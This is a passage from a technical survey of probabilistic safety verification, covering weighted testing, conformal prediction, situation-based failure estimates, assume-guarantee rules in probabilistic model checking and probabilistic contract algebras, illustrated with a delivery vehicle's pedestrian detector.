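The method gives misleading estimates when engineers overlook a way the component can fail. Suppose the detector also misses people in dark clothes in one out of 1,000 crossings without glare. The true failure probability is then about 0.0011. But the campaign contains only about 20 crossings without glare, and there is a 98% chance that the detector gets all of them right. In that case the estimate stays at 0.0001, eleven times too low. Its standard error is also misleadingly small, because the campaign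 recorded 198 failures. The estimate is still correct on average over many campaigns, because in the remaining 2% a single failure with a weight of almost 100 pushes it to about 0.05, which is far too high.

Budde and colleagues measured a similar effect on a model in which a large but rare value, seen about once in 1,000 runs, determines the average. With 500 runs per campaign, the usual 95% interval contained the true average only 39% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality remains valid for weighted samples if it uses the largest possible weight, but in the glare example this gives an error margin of 2.7 on a probability, which is too wide to be informative. Drawing half of the runs from the unchanged operating distribution helps, because then no weight can exceed 2.

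Testers can also concentrate their effort without weights. In the emergency-braking example, Vin and colleagues prove the perception contract for the conditions where the suppliers' guarantees for the radar and laser apply, and run all their tests in the remaining conditions. They report stronger bounds than tests of the whole system gave with the same amount of computation. Engineers still need to know which conditions are uncertain, but the tests can find failures they overlooked within those conditions.

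### Conformal prediction

The methods so far start with a fixed contract and use tests to obtain a probability. In conformal prediction, engineers instead fix the probability and use held-out data to determine what the contract can claim. For example, the detector's contract requires positions "within a fixed position error", and engineers can use conformal prediction to set the size of that error.

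The team runs $n$ crossings that played no part in training, which are called the calibration data. For each crossing it records a score, here the largest position error during the crossing, or infinity if the detector missed somebody. To allow a failure probability of $\varepsilon$, it sorts the scores and takes as its limit $q$ the $k$-th smallest, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil.$$

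The claim for the next crossing is that every reported position will be within $q$ of the true one. At run time, the planner can draw a circle of radius $q$, the prediction set, around each reported person and stay outside it.

The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that the $n$ calibration scores and the new one would be just as likely in any other order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$, so it is one of the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\varepsilon$. The proof requires no assumptions about the neural network or the shape of the error distribution. A bad detector has a large $q$, and if it misses somebody in clearly more than 0.5% of crossings, $q$ will usually be infinite for $\varepsilon = 0.005$.

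With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the rule needs at least 199 crossings, and with exactly 199, $q$ is the largest error. With 1,999 crossings, $q$ is the tenth largest error, so a single unusual crossing no longer determines the contract.

The coverage, the probability that the claim holds, is an average over calibration sets as well as over future crossings. If many teams each calibrated on 199 crossings, about 37% of them would get a limit that fails more often than the intended 0.005, and about 13% would get one that fails more than twice as often. A team that wants 95% confidence that its own limit fails no more often than 0.005 must set the limit to the largest error among 598 crossings. The bound for clean runs gives the same number, because no calibration crossing breaks a limit equal to the largest error, so the campaign counts as a clean run.

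Coverage also averages over situations, so the overall figure can again be good even if the detector often fails at dusk. The team can calibrate separately for dusk, but if 5% of crossings happen then, it needs about 4,000 crossings in total to collect the minimum of 199. Once the vehicle moves to a town with different streets, its crossings are not exchangeable with the calibration data, so the proof no longer applies.

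### A detector that fails in the rain

All these formulas treat test runs as interchangeable. Suppose the detector misses a person in one in 1,000 dry crossings and one in 25 wet crossings, and that 20% of crossings are wet. Its failure probability is $0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.04 = 0.0088$, so it violates its contract.

The dependence on weather is harmless if the team draws the weather independently for each simulated crossing. Every run then fails with the same probability of 0.0088, and the chance of eight or fewer failures in 3,000 runs is below one in 10,000. In real test drives, a vehicle might instead make 300 crossings on each of ten days, with each day either wet or dry. There is an 11% chance that all ten days are dry, in which case about three failures occur and the detector almost certainly passes. Including campaigns with one wet day and unusually few failures, the detector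 passes about 12% of the time, although the team reports 95% confidence. The 3,000 crossings provide little more evidence about rain than ten independent observations would.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, deal with this by replacing the single pooled failure rate with one rate per situation. They divide the operating conditions along dimensions such as weather and time of day, and treat each combination as a situation with a roughly constant failure rate. They intend the data to come from field use, for instance from a detector in shadow mode, which processes real images without influencing the vehicle.

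For the bookkeeping they use subjective logic, which represents an opinion by three numbers that add up to 1. After $r$ successes and $f$ failures in a situation, belief, disbelief and uncertainty are

$$b = \frac{r}{r+f+2}, \qquad d = \frac{f}{r+f+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+f+2}.$$

The expected success probability is $b + a u$, where $a$ is a starting guess, usually 0.5. This is standard Bayesian updating starting from two imaginary runs, by default one success and one failure. When the system is unsure which situation it is in, it splits each observation between the possible situations. For example, a failure when the probability of rain is 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of one in dry weather. The method's figures measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim under that starting guess, so they are not confidence levels in the sense used above.

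A synthetic test simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, covering every combination of rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night. The estimates converged on the true rates, and those for rare situations kept a wide spread, as correct Bayesian updating should produce when its assumptions hold. The simulation always revealed the true situation, so it did not test how the method divides observations among situations.

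The second test used BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images with labels for weather and time of day. Herd and colleagues trained an object detector on it and counted which people it found in the 10,000 validation images:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
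| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

These figures count every person in every still image, however distant, so they are not comparable with a failure probability per crossing. The pooled figure of 0.653 hides the much lower recall (the share of people found) in fog. The paper places fog among the cases where recall "appears adequate" but the evidence is thin, and concludes that it needs more testing or a restriction on use. The counts justify a harsher judgement. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 5 out of 22 runs from about 0.08 to 0.45, so the detector is almost certainly worse in fog than in clear daylight, unless the 22 people appeared in only a handful of images.

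Recombining the situations, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the same 0.653 with 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure. The paper presents this as evidence that the pooled figure is overconfident. But part of the difference must come from the method, since every situation starts with its own two imaginary runs. Dividing the same data among 20 situations raises the average uncertainty about twentyfold, however the detector behaves. The table by situation is more useful, because engineers can use it to decide where to collect data and where not to drive.

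Changing the starting guess from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk from 0.217 to 0.283, but changed the estimate for clear days by only 0.0004. In another check, deliberately assigning some of the clear-day results to the fog case visibly raised the estimate for fog, even when the share of wrong labels was small. Wrong weather labels are therefore most harmful in the rare situations that the method is meant to reveal.

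Each added dimension also multiplies the number of situations. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 situations, and 598 clean runs in each would require more than 600,000 runs. The method leaves out conditions that nobody listed, and it gives old data the same weight as new data even if the component has changed. Herd and colleagues tested it on one component. They suggest that a detector's opinions could serve as evidence for the planner's assumptions, but leave the composition of contracts across components to future work.

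## Assume-guarantee rules in probabilistic model checking

Testing bounds a component's failure probability at some confidence level. If engineers have an exact model of a module, with all its states and probabilities, they can instead calculate the failure probability, with no confidence level attached. This is probabilistic model checking. In 2010 Kwiatkowska and colleagues extended it to systems of several modules, using the threshold contracts described earlier.

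### Probabilistic automata and their composition

A probabilistic automaton has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a list of transitions. Each transition has an action label and a probability distribution over next states. When a state has several transitions, a scheduler picks one.

The controller and the device from the earlier example are both small automata. With probability 0.2, the controller moves to a state in which it sends the shutdown signal without a warning. If the device receives the signal without a warning, it moves to a failure state with probability 0.1.

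Parallel composition combines two automata into one whose states are pairs of their states. Both modules take part in a shared action, such as the warning, and each draws its next state independently. Any other action involves only one module and leaves the other's state unchanged, and the scheduler decides the order. Because the definition makes the draws independent, the engineers have to include heat in the model if a hot day can disturb both the controller and the device. Otherwise, the calculation will ignore it.

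A model checker can compute the lowest success probability of the composed automaton over all schedulers, which is 0.98 for the controller and device. This takes time polynomial in the number of states, but composing modules multiplies their state counts. One system of three processes that Kwiatkowska and colleagues studied has more than two billion states.

### Why comparing visible behaviour is not enough

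One remedy is to replace a large module with a smaller one that it refines. A trace is the sequence of visible actions in a run, and an automaton under a fixed scheduler produces a probability distribution over traces. The natural version of refinement for these models is trace distribution inclusion, which requires that the smaller module can produce every trace distribution that the larger one can. Segala showed in 1995 that this relation can break when one composes each module with the same third module.

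A guessing game illustrates the problem. An early guesser picks heads or tails at the start signal and announces its pick later, while a late guesser picks only when it makes the announcement. On their own, the two have the same trace distributions, because after the start signal each announces "heads" with whatever probability the scheduler produces and "tails" otherwise. So each refines the other.

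When each guesser is composed with a module that tosses a fair coin at the start signal, the early guesser's pick cannot depend on the toss, so it is right with probability at most 1/2. A scheduler for the late guesser can always announce the side that came up, so the late guesser can be right every time. A designer who proved the bound of 1/2 for the early guesser, and then swapped in the late one because it is a refinement, would have a false guarantee.

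Checking the relation is also a problem. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking*, the 2013 journal version of the work, report that there is no known algorithm for deciding whether one automaton's trace distributions include another's. Stricter relations, which compare automata state by state, are preserved under composition, but they are often so detailed that the replacement is hardly smaller than the original. Other researchers restricted how modules may interact, for example by making them all move in step. Kwiatkowska and colleagues allow unrestricted composition and instead summarise a module by a property and its probability.

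### The asymmetric rule

The properties in the rule are safety properties, which require that no sequence of actions from some forbidden set ever occurs. A small automaton can monitor the actions and enter an error state when a forbidden sequence occurs. In the example, the assumption $A$ is that the shutdown signal never comes before a warning, and the guarantee $G$ is that the device never fails. The rule for two modules $M_1$ and $M_2$ is

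$$\frac{\langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_1\, \langle A\rangle_{\ge p_A} \qquad \langle A\rangle_{\ge p_A}\, M_2\, \langle G\rangle_{\ge p_G}}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle G\rangle_{\ge p_G}}.$$

The two premises are above the line. One is that $M_1$ satisfies $A$ with probability at least $p_A$ in any environment, and the other is the threshold contract for $M_2$. The conclusion, below the line, is that the composed system satisfies $G$ with probability at least $p_G$. The rule is asymmetric because it uses an assumption about only one of the modules. $A$ may refer only to actions of $M_1$, and $G$ only to actions of $M_2$ and those in $A$.

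The proof turns a scheduler $\sigma$ of the whole system into schedulers of the separate modules. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, describe this projection as a conditional probability. Given what has happened in $M_1$ so far, the projected scheduler takes each next action with the probability that $\sigma$ would take it, averaged over everything that may have happened in $M_2$. Any property of $M_1$'s actions then has the same probability in $M_1$ under the projected scheduler as in the whole system under $\sigma$. The rest takes three steps:

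1. The premise about $M_1$ covers all of its schedulers, including the projected one, so $A$ has probability at least $p_A$ in the whole system.
2. Project $\sigma$ onto $M_2$, after adding idle steps to $M_2$ for any actions in $A$ that it lacks. $A$ still has probability at least $p_A$.
3. The premise about $M_2$ now gives $G$ a probability of at least $p_G$, and $G$ has the same probability in the whole system.

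Since $\sigma$ could be any scheduler, the conclusion holds for all of them. Because of the averaging, a projection can be random even if $\sigma$ is not, so the premises have to cover schedulers that choose at random. The premise about $M_2$ must also cover partial schedulers, which may stop with some probability, because one module can halt while the other continues.

The rule is sound for the guessing game, but it cannot show that the early guesser is right at most half the time. It describes the guesser only by the probabilities of its announcements. A guesser that is always right announces heads half the time and tails half the time, and the early guesser can do the same. Any assumption about these probabilities that holds for the early guesser therefore also holds for the guesser that is always right. The best bound the rule can give on the probability of a correct guess is 1, although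 the true bound is 1/2.

### Checking the premise about the second module

Standard model checking is enough for the premise about $M_1$. The premise about $M_2$ is harder because it relates two probabilities. Every scheduler that satisfies $A$ with probability at least $p_A$ must also satisfy $G$ with probability at least $p_G$. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore search for a counterexample, a scheduler that satisfies $A$ with probability at least $p_A$ but violates $G$ with probability above $1-p_G$. If none exists, the premise holds. This search is called multi-objective model checking because the scheduler must meet several probability requirements at once.

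The algorithm first combines $M_2$ with the monitors for $A$ and $G$, so that each state records whether either property has already failed. The search is then a linear program, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. Its variables are the average number of times the scheduler takes each transition, and its constraints balance the flow into and out of every state. Solving it takes time polynomial in the size of the combined automaton.

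For the device, two variables are enough. Let $x$ be the probability that the scheduler sends the warning first and $y$ the probability that it sends the shutdown signal first. The worst case is the solution of

$$\text{maximise } 0.1\,y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+y\le 1,\quad 1-y\ge 0.8,\quad x,y\ge 0.$$

The assumption is the constraint $1-y \ge 0.8$. Under it, the device's failure probability is highest at $y=0.2$, where it is 0.02, so $p_G = 0.98$. This equals the result for the whole system, so the rule loses no precision in this case.

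For a general $p_A$, the same program gives $p_G = 0.9 + 0.1\,p_A$. Designers can also solve this equation for $p_A$. If the system must succeed with probability 0.99, the controller must send its warning in at least 90% of cases.

### What happens when the assumption fails

The 0.1 in the linear program comes from a model of the device outside its assumption. Without that model, the integrator would have to replace the 0.1 with 1, and the system guarantee would drop to the 0.8 mentioned earlier. More generally, if the guarantee fails with probability at most $f$ once the assumption is broken, and never otherwise, then

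$$P(G) \ge 1 - f\,(1-p_A).$$

Implication and conditional contracts do not include $f$, and a team that discards all test runs outside the assumption cannot estimate $f$. For the delivery vehicle, $f$ corresponds to how often the vehicle hits a person the detector has missed, so measuring it requires test crossings in which the detector misses someone.

The linear program also allows for the assumption failing at the worst possible moment. Suppose one day in ten is hot, and an unwarned device fails with probability 0.5 on hot days and 0.1 on other days. If the controller omits its warning on 20% of days regardless of the weather, the system fails with probability $0.2 \times (0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1) = 0.028$, so checking the whole system would give a success probability of 0.972.

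The rule gives only 0.94. The premise about the device assumes only that the controller sends warnings on 80% of days, so warnings may be missing on every hot day. In the worst case, half of the missing warnings fall on hot days and half on other days, which gives a failure probability of $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.06$. This is too pessimistic if the weather has no effect on the controller. But if heat does disrupt it, the 0.94 is still correct as long as warnings come on 80% of days overall, whereas the 0.972 may be wrong.

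### Longer chains and other rules

Engineers can apply the rule repeatedly to a chain of modules. In an example from Mertens and colleagues, a sender has a collision with probability below 0.1. Given that bound, a channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, and given the channel's bound, a receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. The whole chain then delivers the message with probability at least 0.7, not 0.8 × 0.7, because the receiver's bound already allows for failed broadcasts.

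Sometimes $M_1$ satisfies the assumption only if $M_2$ behaves well. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a circular rule for this case. It avoids circular reasoning by starting from a property that $M_2$ satisfies in any environment. That property is used to prove the assumption about $M_1$, which is then used to prove the guarantee of $M_2$.

Another of their rules covers modules that share no actions. If the modules satisfy their guarantees with probabilities at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, at least one of the guarantees holds with probability at least $p_1 + p_2 - p_1p_2$. For two separate brakes that each work with probability 0.99, this lower bound is 0.9999. The rule relies on the modules being independent in the model, so the result would be wrong if a single fault could disable both brakes.

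### Case studies

Kwiatkowska and colleagues built the method into PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and ran it on a 2 GHz computer with 2 GB of memory and a 24-hour limit per run. They studied two protocols. In the consensus protocol, the processes in a network use random coin tosses to agree on a value, and an error means that they have not decided by a given round. $K$ in the table is a setting of the coin-toss procedure. In the address protocol, a computer joining a network picks an address and sends probes to check whether the address is already in use. An error means that the computer ends up with a taken address or, in the time-limited version, that it is not ready in time.

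| System | States | Time, whole system | Time, by rules | Error probability, whole system | Error bound, by rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 2 processes, 5 rounds, $K=20$ | 671,894 | 1,347 s | 8.8 s | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| Consensus, 3 processes, 3 rounds, $K=2$ | 1,418,545 | 18,971 s | 29.6 s | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| Consensus, 3 processes, 4 rounds, $K=2$ | 150,487,585 | 78,955 s | 376 s | 0.052 | 0.052 |
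| Consensus, 3 processes, 4 rounds, $K=20$ | 2,028,200,209 | out of memory | 472 s | none | 0.00062 |
| Address, 2 probes | 91,041 | 39 s | 9.3 s | $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ |
| Address, 8 probes | 1,892,952 | 592 s | 108 s | $9.5\times10^{-10}$ | $9.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| Address, 4 probes, 14 time units | 2,288,771 | 128 s | 431 s | $7.0\times10^{-5}$ | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ |

PRISM could not check the whole system in four of the six settings with three processes. It ran out of time in two and out of memory in the other two. The assume-guarantee rules gave a result for all four within eight minutes. For the system with two billion states, the linear program had 141,168 variables. A modern computer would handle larger models, but the number of states would still multiply with each added module.

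The consensus bounds equal the exact values wherever PRISM could calculate them. The address bounds are much weaker, with an error bound about 15 times the true probability with two probes and more than 9,000 times with eight. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call the numerical results "generally good", which seems generous for the address protocol. An integrator who needed an error probability below one in a million would approve the eight-probe system after checking it as a whole, but not after using the rules. In the time-limited version, the rules were also slower in all four settings, because solving the linear programs took longer than PRISM's optimised whole-system methods.

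The linear program can also indicate how loose a bound is. It yields the worst scheduler for $M_2$. Engineers can fix this scheduler and compose the resulting smaller module with $M_1$. The composed system's success probability is at least the true worst case, which therefore lies between that probability and the rule's bound.

The running times do not include finding a suitable assumption $A$, which the engineer has to do first. Later work used learning algorithms to generate assumptions automatically.

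### Probabilities that are not known exactly

The 0.2 and 0.1 in the example are exact by assumption. Mertens and colleagues extend the rules to automata with uncertain probabilities, which they represent in two ways.

Assume-guarantee reasoning can use parameters. Let the controller omit its warning with probability $r$ and an unwarned device fail with probability $s$. If the premise about the controller holds for $r \le 0.2$ and the premise about the device holds for $s \le 0.1$, the system guarantee of 0.98 holds when both conditions do. It also holds for some values that the premises don't cover, such as $r=0.4$ and $s=0.05$, where the system still fails with probability 0.02. Mertens and colleagues find the same kind of gap in their own example. They also prove that if raising a parameter never lowers the success probability of either module under any scheduler, it never lowers that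 of the whole system. Engineers then only have to check the lowest value in the parameter's range.

The other way is to give each transition a set of possible distributions, such as all those with a failure probability between 0.05 and 0.15. An opponent, called nature, chooses one each time the transition occurs. Mertens and colleagues show that the asymmetric rule can give false results for this version.

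In one counterexample, a module in effect tosses a biased coin twice, and the bad outcome is heads followed by tails. The probability of heads is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. If it is the same value $q$ on both tosses, the bad outcome has probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 0.25. But if the module is composed with a partner that changes state between the tosses, the two tosses happen in different states of the composed model, and the probability of heads can differ between them. If it is 0.9 on the first toss and 0.1 on the second, the bad outcome has probability 0.81, so the bound of 0.25 proved for the module alone does not hold for the system.

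The rule also fails when a set of possible probabilities has gaps, for example when a probability is either 0.1 or 0.9. It fails again under a common shortcut for composing intervals, which admits distributions that no pair of modules could produce. Mertens and colleagues recover the rule for sets without gaps, provided that nature may take the whole history into account. An interval from a test campaign describes a single unknown number, so engineers can safely treat that number as a parameter or, more pessimistically, let it vary with the history.

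Mertens and colleagues also correct an error in the journal version of the original theory, which defined a safety property as a set of infinite action sequences. If a system runs forever but from some point on takes only actions that the property does not mention, the sequence of relevant actions is finite. The definition counted this as a violation even though nothing bad had happened. In their counterexample, both premises hold, but the guarantee has probability 0 under this definition when it should have probability 1. Counting harmless finite sequences as safe repairs the theory and fits the existing calculation, which looks for error states.

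Mertens and colleagues give a third kind of rule, in which the assumption is an automaton and strong simulation, a state-by-state comparison, replaces the probabilities. This rule can prove every true guarantee of its kind, because $M_1$ itself can always serve as the assumption, though that choice saves no work. They leave the implementation of all their rules to future work.

### What a learned component lacks

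All these rules need an explicit finite model, with either a known probability or a known range for every transition. A neural-network detector does not come with one. It has far too many possible input images to list each one as a state. Engineers could group the images into situations, but the states would also have to record recent errors, because a detector that misses a person in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next. Engineers cannot derive the transition probabilities from the network's weights. They can build a finite model from test data, but its probabilities then come with confidence levels, which the rules do not handle.

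The detector could still take the place of $M_1$, because the rule needs only the number $p_A$ for that component. With $p_A = 0.995$ from tests, a linear program could check finite models of the planner and the brake controller, including what they do after a missed person. But the premise about $M_1$ must hold under every scheduler, whatever the other modules do, and the tests support 0.995 only for one operating distribution. When the planner slows the vehicle or changes its path, it changes the camera's next images, so the detector's failure rate can depend on the planner.

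## Contract algebras with probabilities

Probabilistic model checking needs a finite model of every module, but an integrator often has only the contracts because the suppliers have not built the parts yet. In the classical theory the contracts are enough, since refinement and composition are operations on contracts. Several groups have added probabilities to this algebra, and their versions differ mainly in where the probability appears. This determines whether the system guarantee still holds when a refined part replaces the original, and what the integrator must know about dependence between the parts.

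### What the contracts specify

Delahaye and Caillaud model the module without probability and have the contract specify a distribution over random inputs. A module satisfies the contract with level $\beta$ if it keeps its guarantee with probability at least $\beta$ over those inputs. This fits a trained detector, which has no randomness of its own. But the contract must then contain a distribution over whole sequences of images, which is hard to write down except as a simulator.

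*Probabilistic Contracts for Component-based Design* (Gössler, Xu and Girault, 2010) assigns probabilities to a module's steps. It models a module as an interactive Markov chain, which has action states, where the module exchanges signals with other modules, and probabilistic states, where it moves at random. A contract is similar, but gives each random move an interval of allowed probabilities. One contract requires a server to reply to a request with a probability between 0.9 and 1. Otherwise the server enters a state in which the contract assumes that no further request arrives. If one does arrive, the server may do anything from then on. A server that replies in one way with probability 0.7 and in another with probability 0.2 satisfies the contract, because the two add up to 0.9.

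These probabilities can change during a run. Gössler and colleagues give the example of a microprocessor that fails more often as it ages. A single distribution over input histories would describe this behavior less naturally.

Hampus and Nyberg (2024) assign probabilities to a module's outputs given its complete input history, as in the earlier example of the two generators. A specification is a set of modules described this way, and a module satisfies it by belonging to the set. The guarantees concern whole histories in continuous time, such as the requirement that a motor not overheat in its first 1,000 seconds, or again within 1,000 seconds of overheating.

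### Replacing a part

In Hampus and Nyberg's theory, refinement is set inclusion. One specification refines another if every module that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Replacing a part with one that satisfies a refined specification therefore cannot weaken the system guarantee, because the old specification already allowed the new part. Checking inclusion between infinite sets is difficult. The 2024 procedure required discrete states and could run forever. The later version expresses assumptions and guarantees as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and always stops.

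Gössler and colleagues check refinement state by state. The refining contract must accept every action that the original accepts, and its random transitions must fit within the original's probability intervals, which a linear program can check. They prove that refining each of two contracts also refines their composition. Two suppliers can therefore refine their contracts separately, and an integrator who has checked the original composition need not check the refined one.

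Their framework also lets several teams write separate contracts for one component, such as one for safety and one for reliability, and merge them. The merging rule requires contracts in which no two possible next states of a random move are compatible. Without this condition, the rule counts some probability twice. The paper gives an example in which two identical contracts are merged and a module satisfies the merged contract but not the originals.

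In Delahaye and Caillaud's algebra, refinement also has a level. If a module satisfies one contract with level $\beta$, and that contract refines another with level $\gamma$, the module satisfies the second with level $\beta\gamma$. This rule is useful when an assumption turns out to be false. Suppose the detector and planner together have level 0.993 for a guarantee that assumes a clean lens, and the engineers then find that mud can cover the lens. They can keep the module contracts and estimate $\gamma$, the probability that the guarantee holds without the assumption, given that it holds with it. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the new level is about 0.983. Multiplying the levels is correct if $\gamma$ is conditional on the modules in use keeping the first contract. If $\gamma$ is calculated from the contracts alone, it can't account for which crossings those modules handle correctly under the first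 contract. It is then safer to subtract each level's shortfall from 1, which changes the result here by less than 0.0001.

### What composition assumes about dependence

Delahaye and Caillaud prove that if two modules satisfy their contracts with levels $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the composed system satisfies the composed contract with level $\beta_1\beta_2$. They obtain the product by restricting which contracts can be composed. The two contracts may not share a random input, and neither module may control an input that the other treats as random. The composed contract uses the product of the two distributions, so the random inputs are independent by definition.

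The detector and the brake controller both depend on the weather, so their contracts cannot be composed if each treats rain as a random input. An engineer could give the rain two names, but the algebra would then make the two independent, which allows rain on the camera without rain on the road. When one module controls an input that another treats as random, Delahaye and Caillaud make the input free. The planner then has to behave correctly whatever the detector reports, and its level may drop sharply.

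Gössler and colleagues multiply the probability intervals when two modules take random steps at the same time, which assumes that the steps are independent. Their case study relies heavily on this assumption. A computation must succeed with probability at least 0.999, but the processor succeeds only with probability $p$. If the system retries once after a failure, both attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, so $p = 0.969$ is enough. Two processors running in parallel both fail with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

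When a processor tries again, its contract includes independence between the attempts, because the interval for $p$ applies to the second attempt whatever happened at the first. A batch of processors in which 3.1% always fail and the rest never do succeeds on 96.9% of single attempts, but it violates the contract, and trying again does not help. Tests of single attempts would not distinguish this batch from processors that satisfy the contract. A neural network run twice on the same image behaves like the batch, since it makes the same mistake both times. For two processors side by side, independence comes from the composition rule instead, and neither contract would show that they share a power supply.

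Hampus and Nyberg do not need independence. If the first module has the distribution $\beta_1$ over its histories $\theta_1$, and $\beta_2(\theta_1)$ is the distribution of the second module's outputs given such a history, the probability that the two histories lie in the sets $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$ is

$$\int_{\Theta_1} \beta_2(\theta_1)(\Theta_2)\,\beta_1(d\theta_1).$$

The generators' guarantee of $0.7 \times 0.8$ is a case of this formula. The product is valid even if the backup depends heavily on the main generator, because the 0.8 holds for every history that satisfies the backup's assumption. The formula covers only systems in which signals flow one way, so the first module must have no inputs and the second may take only the first one's outputs. Hampus and Nyberg adopt this restriction for simplicity, but it excludes the delivery vehicle, whose planner changes what the camera records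 next.

Delahaye and Caillaud had rejected availability, the share of time in which a module keeps its contract, on the grounds that it would not compose. They nevertheless defined satisfaction and refinement for it, alongside reliability, in a 2011 paper with Legay, according to the revised version of Gössler and colleagues' work. If two modules have availabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$, both keep their contracts for at least a share $a_1 + a_2 - 1$ of the time, however the modules depend on each other. This bound is weaker than the product $a_1 a_2$.

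### Chance constraints inside the contract

Li and colleagues keep the classical definitions of satisfaction and refinement and change only the language of the contracts. Their assumptions and guarantees are formulas in stochastic signal temporal logic, whose smallest statements are chance constraints:

$$\mathcal P\{\mu(v) \le 0\} \ge p.$$

Here $v$ contains the state, control input and noise at one time step, and $\mu$ is a function such as 0.3 minus a battery's charge. Larger formulas combine such statements with "not", "or", "always during this interval" and "until". A chance constraint is not true or false of a single run, so the theory defines a "behaviour" as a whole random process.

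As in the example of the comfortable room, the probability applies to single time steps and not to a whole run. Li and colleagues accept this limit because it lets them turn questions about contracts into optimisation problems. They check three properties:

- A contract is compatible if some behaviour satisfies its assumption.
- It is consistent if some behaviour satisfies its guarantee, in saturated form.
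- One contract refines another if its assumption is no stronger and its guarantee no weaker in every behaviour of the system.

Since a contract in this language is either satisfied or not, a refined part can replace the original just as in the classical theory. Composition also requires no knowledge of the dependence between modules, but it keeps their guarantees separate. If two modules each satisfy their own condition with probability 0.95, the composed contract contains both statements but no bound on the probability that both conditions hold at once. Calculating that probability exactly would require the joint distribution of the noise.

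### A two-step example

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that has two state variables, which one can think of as a position $x_{k,1}$ and a speed $x_{k,2}$. The control input $u_k$ also has two entries, and each step changes the state as follows:

$$\begin{aligned} x_{k+1,1} &= x_{k,1} + x_{k,2} + (1 + 0.3\,w_{k,1})\,u_{k,1} - 0.2\,w_{k,2}\,u_{k,2}, \\ x_{k+1,2} &= x_{k,2} + (1 + 0.3\,w_{k,1})\,u_{k,2} - 0.2\,w_{k,2}\,u_{k,1}. \end{aligned}$$

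The noise terms $w_{k,1}$ and $w_{k,2}$ are independent standard normal variables. They multiply the control input $u_k$, so a larger input has a less certain effect. The contract assumes that the position starts between 1 and 2. It guarantees that the probability of the position being at most 1 after two steps is below 0.7.

To simplify, suppose that the controller acts only in the first step, and let $s$ be the sum of the two entries of $u_0$. Working through the two steps shows that the final position is normally distributed, with mean and standard deviation

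$$m = x_{0,1} + 2x_{0,2} + s, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2}\;|s| \approx 0.361\,|s|.$$

A normal variable with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is at most 1 with probability at least 0.7 exactly when $m + 0.524\,\sigma \le 1$, where 0.524 is the 70th percentile of the standard normal distribution. This turns the chance constraint into an ordinary inequality, and the contract holds when that inequality fails.

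Let the system start at position 1.5 with speed 0. With $s = -0.6$, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.216. The left side is 1.013, so the contract holds, and the probability of ending at or below 1 is 0.68. With $s = -0.7$, the left side falls to 0.93, the probability rises to 0.79, and the contract does not hold. The contract stops holding when $s$ falls below about $-0.62$.

A second contract in the paper assumes only that the position starts at 3 or less, and guarantees that the position has a probability below 0.6 of being at most 2 after two steps. This contract refines the first because its assumption is broader and its guarantee implies the first one's. Any position that is at most 1 is also at most 2, so the probability of being at most 1 must also be below 0.6.

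Li and colleagues also report that the first contract is consistent, but this is a weak result. The saturated guarantee is true whenever the assumption is false, so a starting position of 0 is enough to prove consistency. In this example, the controller can keep the guarantee from any starting position by pushing hard enough. In general, it is more useful to know whether the controller can keep the guarantee from every starting position the assumption allows, which the consistency check does not show.

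### Turning formulas into optimisation problems

A solver must find a starting state and control inputs that make a whole formula true. Li and colleagues encode this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each part of the formula receives a variable $b$ for each time step, which can only be 0 or 1. For a chance constraint with the translated inequality $S \le 0$, they add

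$$S \le (1-b)\,M,$$

where $M$ is a very large number. If $b=1$, the inequality must hold, and if $b=0$, nothing follows. Further constraints link the variables, so that "always" has the value 1 only if its statement has the value 1 at every step in the interval.

Because the standard deviation $\sigma$ is the square root of a sum of squares, the inequality can describe a non-convex region, depending on $p$ and on whether the formula negates the constraint. Solvers handle such regions slowly, so Li and colleagues replace $\sigma$ with linear bounds. Since $\sigma$ is the length of a vector, it is at most the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries and at least that sum divided by the square root of the number of entries.

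In the example, the vector has five entries. With the symmetric square root of the covariance matrix, the true value of $0.361|s|$ lies between bounds of $0.228|s|$ and $0.510|s|$. For a start at position 1.5 with speed 0, the lower bound proves that the contract holds for backward pushes up to 0.57, and the upper bound proves that it does not hold beyond 0.68. The push of 0.6 is between these limits, so the method cannot decide whether the contract holds, although it does.

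The same logic applies to whole formulas. An under-approximation is a set of constraints strict enough that every solution satisfies the formula. An over-approximation is a set loose enough that every behaviour satisfying the formula is a solution. The formula is therefore satisfiable if the under-approximation has a solution, and unsatisfiable if the over-approximation has none. To check refinement, the solver looks for a counterexample, so it proves refinement when the over-approximation of the formula describing a counterexample has no solution.

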